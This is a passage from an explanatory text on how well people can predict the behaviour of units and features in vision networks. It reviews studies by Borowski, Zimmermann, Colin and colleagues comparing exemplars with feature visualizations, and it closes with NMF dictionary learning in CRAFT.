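A two-sided test also counts results equally far below chance, which doubles these values to 0.099 and 0.043. At the usual 5% level, people must therefore give at least 21 correct answers (70%) for a unit to show that they can predict it better than chance.

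Units that people understand only slightly will often miss this threshold:

| True share of correct answers | Probability of at least 21 out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 18% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 94% |

Thirty answers also give only a rough estimate. If 24 are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%, so 30 answers aren't enough to reliably rank a unit that scores 80% above one that scores 70%. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger, because one misleading set of images affects three answers.

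Scores are also easy to overrate because they start at 50%. Suppose a person knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest:

```
score = k + (1 − k) / 2        so        k = 2 · score − 1
```

A score of 80% then means that the person knew the answer in 60% of trials, and a score of 67% means that they knew it in 34%. Participants are often partly sure, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

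### Exemplars and synthetic images on InceptionV1

Borowski and colleagues first ran the test in a laboratory with ten people familiar with convolutional networks. They used 45 units of InceptionV1. They picked 36 at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the nine blocks, and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Every participant did the task with exemplars, with feature visualizations made by the 2017 method, and without any references.

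Without references, participants' accuracy was close to chance, so the queries alone provided little information about the answer. Feature visualizations raised accuracy to 82%, and exemplars raised it to 92%. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with exemplars than with feature visualizations.

A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without such a background, and covered 80 units. It also varied the number of references. The team later repeated the comparison online with 260 people and nine units, as *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports in its appendix. The table gives the share of correct answers:

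| Experiment | References | Exemplars | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, laboratory | nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second, laboratory | nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Online repeat | nine strong, nine weak | 84% | 65% |
| Second, laboratory | one strong | 73% | 64% |

Exemplars scored higher than feature visualizations in every comparison. Between the first row and the third, the score for feature visualizations fell by 17 points, while the score for exemplars fell by 8. The last row matters in practice because publications often show a single picture per unit, and one picture of either kind was much less useful than a full set of exemplars.

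Experts did no better than lay people in the second experiment, although groups of 10 and 13 are too small to rule out a modest difference. The hand-picked units were at most slightly easier to predict than the random ones, which weakens critics' suspicion that published examples are unusually clear.

The comparison may favour exemplars, since the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs on the grounds that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. That justifies the test as a measure of usefulness, but feature visualizations may still reveal something the test doesn't capture. The synthetic images also activated units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

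Accuracy was fairly high at most depths and slightly lower in the first and last blocks. Difficult units tended to have varied references, respond to patterns without an everyday name, or depend on very small details, such as eyes. But the type of reference could matter as much as the unit. For each type, only four of ten participants were right about the hardest unit, but nine of ten were right about that same unit with the other type. Ten answers is a small sample, but a low score with one type of reference is clearly not enough to call a unit incomprehensible.

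### Accurate answers without a feeling of understanding

Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well a unit's feature visualizations explained its exemplars, on a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The three units in this task came from a published selection of particularly interpretable ones, so the ratings should have been about as high as possible. But individual ratings varied widely, and the average was neutral. Participants in the second experiment rated the units again at the end, and only one of the three was rated significantly more intuitive than before.

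The same kind of image had helped people reach 82% accuracy in the main task, so they could evidently match a texture or a shape without feeling that the picture explained anything. Several described the synthetic images as exhausting, and four trusted their first gut feeling more than longer thought. The researchers were often surprised by correct answers and could not tell how participants had found them. People may therefore choose correctly by noticing a similarity they never put into words, which is enough for this test but would not help anyone describe the unit.

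### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A person can correctly choose an image of soup over one of a kitten as the image that activates a unit more, without knowing what about the soup activates it. The main experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* addresses this by showing two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit, each with a square covering a different place. The person has to decide which copy activates the unit more, meaning which square hides less of what the unit responds to.

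To make the two copies, a program tries every position for the square and keeps the ones that leave the highest and the lowest activation. Suppose a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball on a lawn gives an activation of 10. With invented numbers, the program might find:

| Square covers | Activation |
|---|---|
| Corner of the lawn | 9.8 |
| Dog's back | 8.5 |
| Dog's head | 7 |
| Ball | 3 |

The queries would be two copies of the image, one with the lawn covered and one with the ball covered. Someone who has learned that the unit responds to balls will choose the copy with the lawn covered. Someone who thinks it responds to dogs will have to guess, because the dog is equally visible in both. But a person who knows nothing about the unit may also choose correctly, because a patch of lawn seems unlikely to matter.

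The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1, two from each block. Its squares were 90 pixels wide, which is 40% of the width of the image, and had the average colour of the pixels they covered. Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference, and two of the researchers did the task with all five:

| References | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
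| Exemplars | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Exemplars, blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Feature visualizations did no better than exemplars, although their main claimed advantage is that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Even the blurred exemplars, which point to the important patch, didn't help more. The researchers' own scores suggest that participants' inattention doesn't explain these results.

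The team then calculated how well some simple rules would do without any information about the unit:

| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Keep the centre of the photograph visible | 49% |
| Keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Cover the area with less contrast | 63% |
| Cover the area that people are less likely to look at | 61% |

People therefore scored about 7 points higher with references than without them, and about 4 points higher than the best rules. The margin of error on the score for feature visualizations was also 4 points. On average, people learned little from the references about which part of an image a unit depends on, even though the same kinds of reference work well in the standard test.

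Participants' choices also suggest that they often relied on what stood out. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, participants who saw exemplars scored 0.33 for agreement with each other and 0.40 for agreement with the rule about where people look. With feature visualizations, agreement between participants was only 0.14.

Accuracy varied widely between units. People did very well on a few, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black, but scored close to chance on many others. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. The activations in the example above, 9.8 and 3, are far enough apart to make the question fair, but for some photographs the two values were much closer. The squares are also so large that one could hide a dog's eyes, nose and mouth together, so the test can't show whether someone knows which of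 these matters.

Later work suggests that the type of picture can affect people's accuracy. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the human experiment on MACO used this same occlusion test, and both the visualization method and the network affected accuracy. However, the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a known class, so the result may not carry over to intermediate units.

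### Nine networks compared

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that later networks would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it may have less need to store several features in one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions that are more like people's. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running the standard test on nine networks:

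| Network | What sets it apart | Correlation of score with depth |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | smallest, 6.8 million parameters | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | common point of comparison | 0.16 |
| WideResNet-50 | more channels per layer | −0.16 |
| DenseNet-201 | many more layers | 0.17 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.09 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | trained on 400 million images with captions | 0.39 |
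| ConvNeXt-B | largest, 89 million parameters | −0.09 |
| ViT-B | transformer | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B | transformer, trained on the same 400 million images | 0.64 |

For each network, the researchers chose 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. They recruited online workers until 63 had passed their checks for each network and type of reference. Each worker did 40 real trials and five with an obvious answer, and had to get at least four of the obvious ones right. The published dataset covers 767 units and has more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed all the checks. The results below use only those.

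Discarding 43% of the answers is strict. Some of the rejected workers had taken part before, clicked too fast or always chosen the same position. But others had repeatedly failed the practice trials, and some of them may have been trying hard. The scores therefore describe attentive people who can learn the task, and the average person might do somewhat worse.

With exemplars, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Colin and colleagues report 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer ViT. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and ViT scored lower. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to their interpretability scores. The similarity of a network's decisions to people's didn't predict its interpretability score either.

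The study is good evidence against a gain of 10 points, the difference the researchers had decided beforehand would matter in practice, but it can't rule out a gain of two or three points. In a pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 0.15 (15 points). With 84 units per network, that gives a margin of error of about 3 points for each network's average and about 4.5 points for the difference between two networks.

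It is harder to say whether scale itself has no effect, because the networks differ in many ways at once. CLIP ResNet-50 was trained on far more images than ResNet-50, but it was also trained to match them with captions instead of labels. The researchers also sampled only from the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet, but from almost all layers in the other convolutional networks. If the ends of blocks are easier to understand, GoogLeNet had an advantage.

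The result also doesn't show whether superposition makes units hard to predict. A larger network may learn more features, leaving it with as many features per unit as before.

Scores varied much more between the units of one network than between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that would identify in advance which units are easy to understand. Neither how concentrated a unit's response was in one part of the image nor how few images it responded to was reliably related to its score.

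### Synthetic images and the robust network

Feature visualizations were less helpful than exemplars on every network where Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two. They left out the transformers because they found no satisfactory visualization method for them. Scores with visualizations were also lower for more accurate networks. This may be due more to the visualizations than to the units, since researchers had originally tuned the method for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, but left the rest of the method unchanged.

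The robust ResNet-50 was an exception. With feature visualizations, people did substantially better on it than on the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than on every other network except GoogLeNet. This is probably because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine, meaningless patterns, so the optimiser has to produce more visible ones. This agrees with the finding that adversarial training made a network's metamers easier to recognise.

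The improvement came mainly from better feature visualizations, though. With exemplars, the robust network scored about as well as the others, and exemplars were still far more helpful than its feature visualizations. When people saw exemplars, their confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost all networks, but with feature visualizations this was true for two networks at most.

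### Little effect of depth

The table gives the correlation between each layer's position and its average score. Only the correlations for the two CLIP networks are statistically significant, and both are positive, so people did better on the later layers of those networks. The correlations don't show the drop in scores from early to late layers that we should see if features simply became harder to understand as they became more complex.

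Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. The captions are another possible cause. Representing things people talk about helps a network match images with sentences, and the network probably represents them mostly in its later layers.

For the other seven networks, the study could have missed a moderate trend. DenseNet-201 has more than 200 layers, so 84 units are fewer than one per layer, and each unit's score is imprecise. But a steep decline would probably have been visible. People seem to match photographs by a complicated pattern about as well as by a simple one, as long as the pattern is strongly present in one photograph and absent from the other.

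### What the test assumes

The test treats each unit as one feature. If a network stores features as directions across several units, a person could understand every feature and still do badly on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They argue that looking at single units can't be entirely misguided, since people beat chance, but accept that this doesn't rule out other ways of storing features. Beating chance is a low standard, since people would probably do it even for the random mixture of AlexNet's units that seemed to respond to heads.

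A high score doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning either. If half of a unit's strongest images show cats and half show cars, the probability that all nine references show only cats or only cars is 2 × 0.5⁹, or 0.4%. Participants would nearly always see both, and could match a new cat to the cats. If only a tenth of the images show cars, the query will be a car in 10% of trials, and no reference will show a car in 39% of those (0.9⁹), so participants would lack a matching reference in 4% of all trials. The test is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute over 4e:55, because people could score well whether they saw Vs or a mixture of cats and cars.

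The other assumption is that extreme images represent what the unit responds to in general. The 200 strongest images in a training set of 1.3 million are less than 0.02% of it, and the test doesn't cover the rest. With AlexNet's Monarch unit, for example, a participant who thought "butterfly" would be right in almost every trial, even though the unit is a poor detector of Monarchs. Scores fall sharply when the queries are less extreme. Even with extreme queries, people can sometimes succeed by ruling out the wrong photograph.

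## How the difficulty and design of the test change the result

The scores of about 80% come from tests that used photographs from the two ends of each unit's activation range. To see how much the scores depend on this choice, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of their nine networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, with query images from closer to the middle of the range. The reference images still came from the extremes.

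### Less extreme photographs

The harder versions take the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the training images do. The weakly activating query comes from the matching low percentile, such as the 1st for the 99th. The last column of the table gives the activation in standard deviations above the average, assuming for simplicity that activations follow a bell curve.

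| Level | Position of the strong query | Training images that activate the unit more | Activation on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | rank 181–200 | about 190 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 13,000 | 2.3 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 65,000 | 1.6 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 195,000 | 1.0 |

Accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, with a steep drop from easy to medium on both networks. The researchers tested feature visualizations as references only on the ordinary ResNet-50 and at only one harder level, where accuracy fell close to chance. By mistake, the difficulty levels shared only 63 of their 80 units, but the decline looked the same when the researchers included only those 63.

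The step to medium, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe as a small change, is small in percentiles but moves the strong query from about 190th place to about 13,000th. A considerable drop in performance is therefore not that surprising. But even the very hard level is easier than predicting a unit's response to arbitrary photographs. Its two queries are 70 percentile points apart, and two photographs drawn at random would be closer than that 91% of the time. People who struggle at this level would probably do even worse on most pairs of ordinary images.

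Individual units also lost very different amounts of accuracy, and a unit's score on the easy test did not reliably predict its loss. A high score on the easy test therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on a harder one. Units that were easier on the first test may still be easier on the harder one, however. For example, if one unit falls from 95% to 80% and another from 80% to 65%, the loss is unrelated to the starting score, but the first unit is still easier. Some of the variation in loss is noise. With 30 answers per unit at each level, chance alone would give the measured loss for a single unit a standard deviation of about 11 points.

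Changing the references can also change how units rank. On the easy test, the correlation between a unit's score with exemplars and its score with feature visualizations was 0.46 for WideResNet-50 and 0.37 for GoogLeNet, but only 0.11 for ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50. Describing a unit as "easy to understand" is therefore not very informative unless the references and queries are specified.

### Whether the harder test is fair

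The harder test might be unfair if a unit behaves differently at different levels of activation. For example, if a unit responded very strongly to volcanoes and moderately to tents, the references would show volcanoes and the harder queries tents, so participants would have no chance to learn the answer. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the distribution of such a unit's activations should have a separate peak for each behaviour. They plotted the distributions of 15 randomly chosen units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They therefore expect the harder queries to show the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

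The argument rules out large, clearly separate groups of images, but it has weaknesses. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder tests used ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. Two groups can also overlap so much that they form one peak. For equally common groups that follow bell curves of the same width, this happens when their centres are at most two standard deviations apart.

A rare group of images could also be too small to see in the plot. Each ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, or 0.1% of the total. Even if every volcano activated the unit far more than any other image, the volcanoes would form a peak about a thousandth as high as the main one, or a tenth of a millimetre on a chart where the main peak is ten centimetres high.

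If a unit detects a single class, such as volcanoes, images of that class appear only above about the 99.9th percentile. A query from the 99th percentile would have to show something else, perhaps a bare mountain, and a participant who had correctly worked out that the unit detects volcanoes would have to guess. Part of the steep drop at medium difficulty could therefore come from units with a clear but rare pattern rather than from units that people had misunderstood.

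Whether that is unfair depends on what the score is for. If the aim is to predict everything a unit passes to the next layer, including moderate activations, the low score is right, because a person who knows only about volcanoes may have understood just a small part of the unit. The easy test is more suitable for finding out whether the unit's strongest responses have a recognisable cause.

A low score on the harder test also doesn't show that people couldn't learn the unit's general behaviour, because they saw only examples of its extremes and had to extrapolate. A fairer test would add references from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. If accuracy recovered, the original choice of examples would explain the low score, but if accuracy stayed low, the unit's moderate responses would be hard to understand in themselves.

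### Ruling out the wrong photograph

On the easy test, people can also be right without learning what activates the unit. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) describes two ways to solve a trial. A participant can notice what the strongly activating references have in common and pick the query that has it, or notice what the weakly activating references have in common and pick the query that doesn't have it.

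Colin and colleagues present a trial in which the weakly activating references clearly show corn, while the strongly activating ones are much harder to describe. One query also shows corn, so the participant can infer that the other must be the answer, having learned only that the unit does not detect corn.

To measure how much this shortcut contributes, Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment on two of the networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32. They left the weakly activating references in place but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images contain little or no information about the unit's preferred pattern, so participants who relied on that pattern should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32:

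| Network | Participants | Trials | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

The queries alone probably don't explain these scores, because Borowski and colleagues' participants were close to chance on InceptionV1 when they had no references. Participants more likely got the information they needed from the weakly activating references.

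For many convolutional units, the network discards much of the information about what the unit doesn't respond to, which weakens the objection that knowing this is part of understanding the unit. Many activations in the 2023 study come from before ReLU, which then removes the negative values. With the edge filter, a participant could choose correctly every time by learning to recognise the bright-to-dark edges in the weakest images, without noticing the dark-to-bright edges that the next layer receives.

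The shortcut may also explain some of the drop on the harder tests. A weakly activating query from the 5th or 15th percentile should look less like the weakly activating references than one from the bottom of the range, which would make it harder to rule out. Accuracy would then fall even if people understood the preferred pattern equally well at each level. Repeating the control with queries from the 95th percentile would show how much of the drop this explains.

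### ResNet-50 and the transformer compared again

According to Colin and colleagues, correcting for the shortcut reverses the published order of the two networks. Subtracting the control scores reduces ResNet-50's result from 83% to 23 points and ViT-B/32's from 80% to about 26 points (Colin and colleagues give 27).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, measures the usefulness of an explanation by the same kind of subtraction:

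```
usefulness = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)
```

This leaves open what "without explanation" should mean in a test with two sets of references. Removing both sets brings accuracy close to 50%, at least on InceptionV1. If the same is true of ResNet-50, its references together add about 33 points, 23 of which come from the strongly activating ones. Removing both sets is the better baseline for testing whether the whole display helps people, while removing only the strongly activating set is better for testing whether people recognise the preferred pattern.

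Subtraction is also only one possible correction. Suppose that a participant recognises the preferred pattern in a share k of trials, and in the rest falls back on the shortcut, which succeeds with probability b:

```
score = k + (1 − k) · b        so        k = (score − b) / (1 − b)
```

For ResNet-50, k is (0.83 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.575. For ViT-B/32, it is (0.80 − 0.536) / 0.464 = 0.569. The order of the networks therefore depends on the calculation:

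| Comparison | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Points above the control | 23 | 26 |
| Share of trials in which people recognised the pattern | 58% | 57% |

All three differences are well within the margin of error. The published lead was 3 points, with a margin of about 4.5. Subtracting the control scores gives the other network a lead of about 3 points, but it also adds the uncertainty in those scores, which raises the margin to more than 5. The safest conclusion is that the test found no reliable difference between the two networks, before or after the correction.

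The control results are good evidence that the shortcut helps more with some networks than with others. The two control scores differ by 6.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat more if we allow for repeated answers from the same people. This gap is larger than many of the differences among the nine networks in the 2023 study. The control scores of the other seven could fall inside or outside this range, so we can't justify comparing their published scores to within a few points.

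Comparing only two networks isn't enough to explain the gap. Convolution might be responsible, since a filter that subtracts some inputs from others can have a recognisable opposite pattern as well as a preferred one. But the 2023 study also took units from convolution layers, normalisation layers and block outputs in ResNet-50, and from only one type of layer in the transformer, which might also explain the gap.

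### Clicking on a feature and describing it

An earlier study of convolutional networks kept the two-choice format but matched the categories of the images, which makes the shortcut less useful. Colin and colleagues replaced that format with the clicking and description tasks mentioned in the first section.

The study used six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The features were directions that sparse autoencoders found in a late layer of each model, rather than units.

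Colin and colleagues took 559 photographs from different categories and found the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of each photograph, so that the test would use features that matter to the models. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Before answering, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in them, and a synthetic image made with MACO. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

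Colin and colleagues chose to test many features rather than collect many answers per feature, based on a pilot with 80 units of DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the pilot data. The average from 30 units varied by about 0.014, while the average from all 80 units with only three trials each on a single image varied by 0.028. For comparing whole models, testing more features is therefore a better use of money than testing each one thoroughly, but it makes the scores for individual features less reliable.

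A correct click is harder to define than a correct choice between two photographs. Colin and colleagues compare each click with a heatmap made by RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image many times and records the effect on the feature. They don't use the heatmap's value directly, because a feature that is active all over the image would then reward almost any click. They convert it with this formula:

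```
p    share of pixels whose value is no higher than at the clicked pixel
m    the same share for the heatmap's average value

score = 0.5 · p / m                           if p is below m
score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)         otherwise
```

Suppose a feature responds to a dog's nose and 80% of the pixels are below the heatmap's average, so m = 0.8. A click near the nose, on a pixel hotter than 90% of the image, scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.75. A click on the lawn, on a pixel hotter than 40%, scores 0.5 · 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25. A click on the hottest pixel scores 1. The reported scores are these values multiplied by 100.

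Colin and colleagues call the scale "chance-anchored" because a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. However, random clicks average 0.5 only if half of the pixels are above the heatmap's average. In the example, 80% of random clicks would land below the average and score 0.25 on average, and the other 20% would score 0.75, so the overall average would be 0.35. Random clicks would score lower for features concentrated in a small area, so the formula doesn't favour such features.

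A participant in the click test might score well above 0.5 without understanding the feature by always clicking on the main object. The study selected features that help a model classify the photograph, and many of these probably lie on that object. In the occlusion test on InceptionV1, a similar strategy worked better than the guesses people made without references. The formula adjusts for the shape of the heatmap but not for this strategy. Asking people to click without seeing any references would show how large the effect is for each model.

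Colin and colleagues score how well each description fits the images that activate the feature most strongly, measured with a CLIP model, and how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. On the first measure, descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19 on average.

### Results for six transformers

The table gives each model's median scores. It includes a second set of click scores, for which Colin and colleagues compared the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

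| Model | Training | Clicks, RISE | Clicks, HSIC | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | no labels | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | no labels | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

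ViT-B scored higher on every measure in the table than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than comparable models trained with labels. They suggest that foundation models may develop features that are effective for the task but hard for people to understand.

The gaps between models depend heavily on the method used to make the heatmaps. ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points with RISE but only 1.4 points with HSIC. ViT-S is slightly ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP with RISE but about 3 points behind them with HSIC. The low ranking of SigLIP and DINOv2 is more certain because they are the bottom two with both methods.

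The descriptions, which don't rely on a click, support the result for ViT-B. When Colin and colleagues rescored them with six other models that connect images with text, ViT-B still scored higher than SigLIP every time. Using whole photographs instead of small patches also made little difference. The differences between the models are modest, though, with ViT-B scoring 0.083 and SigLIP 0.063 relative to the level for unrelated descriptions.

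The autoencoders could also have affected the comparison, since each model needed its own. When Colin and colleagues retrained them from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Counting only the features that reappeared changed each model's click score by at most 3.3 points, and ViT-S and ViT-B still scored higher than the other models.

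### Correlations across six averages

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that separate the more interpretable models from the less interpretable ones. One of these is locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. They measure it with an index that is 1 if all the heat is on one pixel and 0 if every pixel is equally hot:

```
locality = (√n − sum / length) / (√n − 1)

n        number of pixels
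sum      sum of their values
length   square root of the sum of their squared values
```

In an image of four pixels, the index is (2 − 1) / 1 = 1 for the values 1, 0, 0, 0 and (2 − 4/2) / 1 = 0 for the values 1, 1, 1, 1. For the values 1, 1, 0, 0 it is 0.59, whether the two pixels with value 1 are adjacent or in opposite corners, because the index does not depend on position.

Another property is agreement with people's judgements of similarity. Coarse judgements compare very different things, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine judgements compare things within a category, such as two species of butterfly. The table gives correlations across the six models:

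| Property of the model | Clicks | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling every part of an image | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping the parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS dataset | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels dataset | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
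| Fine similarity, NIGHTS dataset | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Each of these correlations is calculated from six points, so only values beyond about ±0.81 are statistically significant. Even the correlation of 0.91 between locality and clicks is compatible with true values from about 0.4 to 0.99. The study also compared each of eleven properties with three scores, which makes it more likely that some correlations arose by chance.

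One of the study's technical checks shows how easily large correlations arise. How well each autoencoder reproduced its model's activations has a correlation of about −0.76 with the click scores. This is more plausibly because the autoencoders happened to work better on some of the models with low scores than because people understand features better when the autoencoder reproduces activations less accurately.

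The small sample weakens the negative findings just as much. Colin and colleagues describe interpretability as unrelated to performance, but the correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy is compatible with anything from −0.93 to 0.54. More accurate models could have much less interpretable features or somewhat more interpretable ones, so the data don't show a trade-off but are far from ruling one out.

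The effect of locality may also come partly from the test's design. RISE heatmaps are used to calculate the index, to show participants the feature, and to score their answers in the main click measures. If a heatmap is diffuse, participants get a vague hint and their clicks are scored against a vague target. The description scores avoid the vague target but not the vague hint. Still, a diffuse heatmap may accurately represent a diffuse feature, in which case the difficulty comes from the feature rather than the test.

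DINOv2 and DINOv3 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both learned without labels, but DINOv3 has a training objective that explicitly encourages local features, and it had a click score 8.6 points higher. This is some evidence that locality matters, though the two models differ in other ways too. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse similarity may also vary together, so six models aren't enough to show which of them matters.

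None of the six models is a convolutional network. A convolutional channel has a fixed theoretical receptive field, while a transformer can combine information from the whole image in every layer. We therefore can't assume that locality would separate clear convolutional networks from unclear ones in the same way.

### Why locality mattered in one study and not the other

The 2023 study had already tested locality on convolutional networks and found almost no effect. For each unit in seven networks, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the local contrast of its feature maps, which should be higher if the response has a clear peak. The correlation between this contrast and the units' interpretability scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the networks. It was most negative for ResNet-50, where units with higher contrast were slightly harder to understand.

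They also tested whether sparse units, which respond to few things, are easier to understand. The share of inactive entries in a unit's feature maps did not reliably predict how easy the unit was to understand. The share of images for which the whole map was inactive was a somewhat better predictor in three networks, with correlations of 0.40 for the CLIP ResNet-50, 0.34 for DenseNet-201 and 0.29 for the robust ResNet-50. The correlation was close to zero for GoogLeNet and the ordinary ResNet-50.

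Noise in the scores can't explain the weak results for locality. With 30 answers per unit, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.44, which 84 units are enough to detect. The more likely explanations involve what each study compared.

The 2023 study compared units within a network, while the 2026 study compared the averages of whole models. A relationship between averages can exist without any relationship between units, as in this invented example:

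| | Locality of three units | Their scores | Average locality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 72, 70, 71 | 0.3 | 71 |
| Network B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 84, 82, 83 | 0.6 | 83 |

Network B's units are more local and score higher, but within each network the more local units score slightly lower. Something else about network B, such as its training data, could have caused both differences. To find out whether making a feature more local makes it easier to understand, researchers would also need to examine how locality relates to scores within each network.

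Which features are easiest to identify also depends on the test. When participants have to click on a feature, it helps if the feature is confined to one place. In the two-choice test, participants match whole photographs, and a texture that fills the picture can be at least as easy to match as a small object. Borowski and colleagues found that units that depended on very small details were often difficult.

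The two measures of locality also differ. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the contrast over the maps from all validation images, most of which hardly activate the unit, while Colin and colleagues used only the nine photographs that activated a feature most strongly. The contrast measure also seems to depend on the size of a unit's activations, since contrast values exceed 1,000 in GoogLeNet and stay below 20 in ConvNeXt. A unit could therefore have a high contrast just because its activations are large.

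Researchers could check some of these explanations without recruiting anyone, because *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*, the public dataset from the 2023 study, includes the reference images as well as the answers. They could calculate the newer locality index for the reference images of its convolutional units to see whether the choice of measure explains the difference in results. If the correlation stayed near zero, they could run the click test on the same units to see whether the choice of task explains it.

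## Whether combinations of units are easier to understand than single units

The prediction tests on convolutional networks described so far covered only single units. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection showed that random mixtures of units match human concepts less often than single units do, but it did not test carefully chosen mixtures. Dictionary learning chooses mixtures by looking for a set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to reproduce a layer's response to any image.

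### Factorising a layer's activations

One form of dictionary learning is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). A program records a layer's activations in a table A, with one row per image and one column per unit. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to A:

```
A ≈ Z Dᵀ      with no negative entries in Z or D

A   n images × p units
D   p units × k directions     (the dictionary)
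Z   n images × k directions    (how strongly each direction is present)
```

In this small example, each object activates two of three units:

```
                  A                 Z                          Dᵀ
               units 1-3      directions 1-3               units 1-3

cat             2  2  0          2  0  0       direction 1   1  1  0
car             1  0  1    =     0  1  0    ×  direction 2   1  0  1
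teapot          0  3  3          0  0  3       direction 3   0  1  1
cat and car     2  1  1          1  1  0
```

Every unit is mixed, so unit 1 would have both cats and cars among its exemplars. The directions separate the objects, and the last row of Z correctly lists one cat and one car.

But the table has another exact solution, in which each direction is one unit and Z equals A. Z has nine non-zero entries in this solution and five in the first. Preferring the first therefore means assuming that a good description of an image uses few features.

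Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied NMF to convolutional networks in *CRAFT*. To study a class such as "chain saw", they collect the images that the network assigns to it, rightly or wrongly, cut out crops and enlarge each crop to the normal input size. They average each feature map in the chosen layer to get one row of A per crop, then factorise A. People can then look at the crops with the highest values for each direction. In a ResNet-50, the directions for "chain saw" seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new image, they keep the dictionary fixed and find the non-negative strengths that best reproduce the activations.

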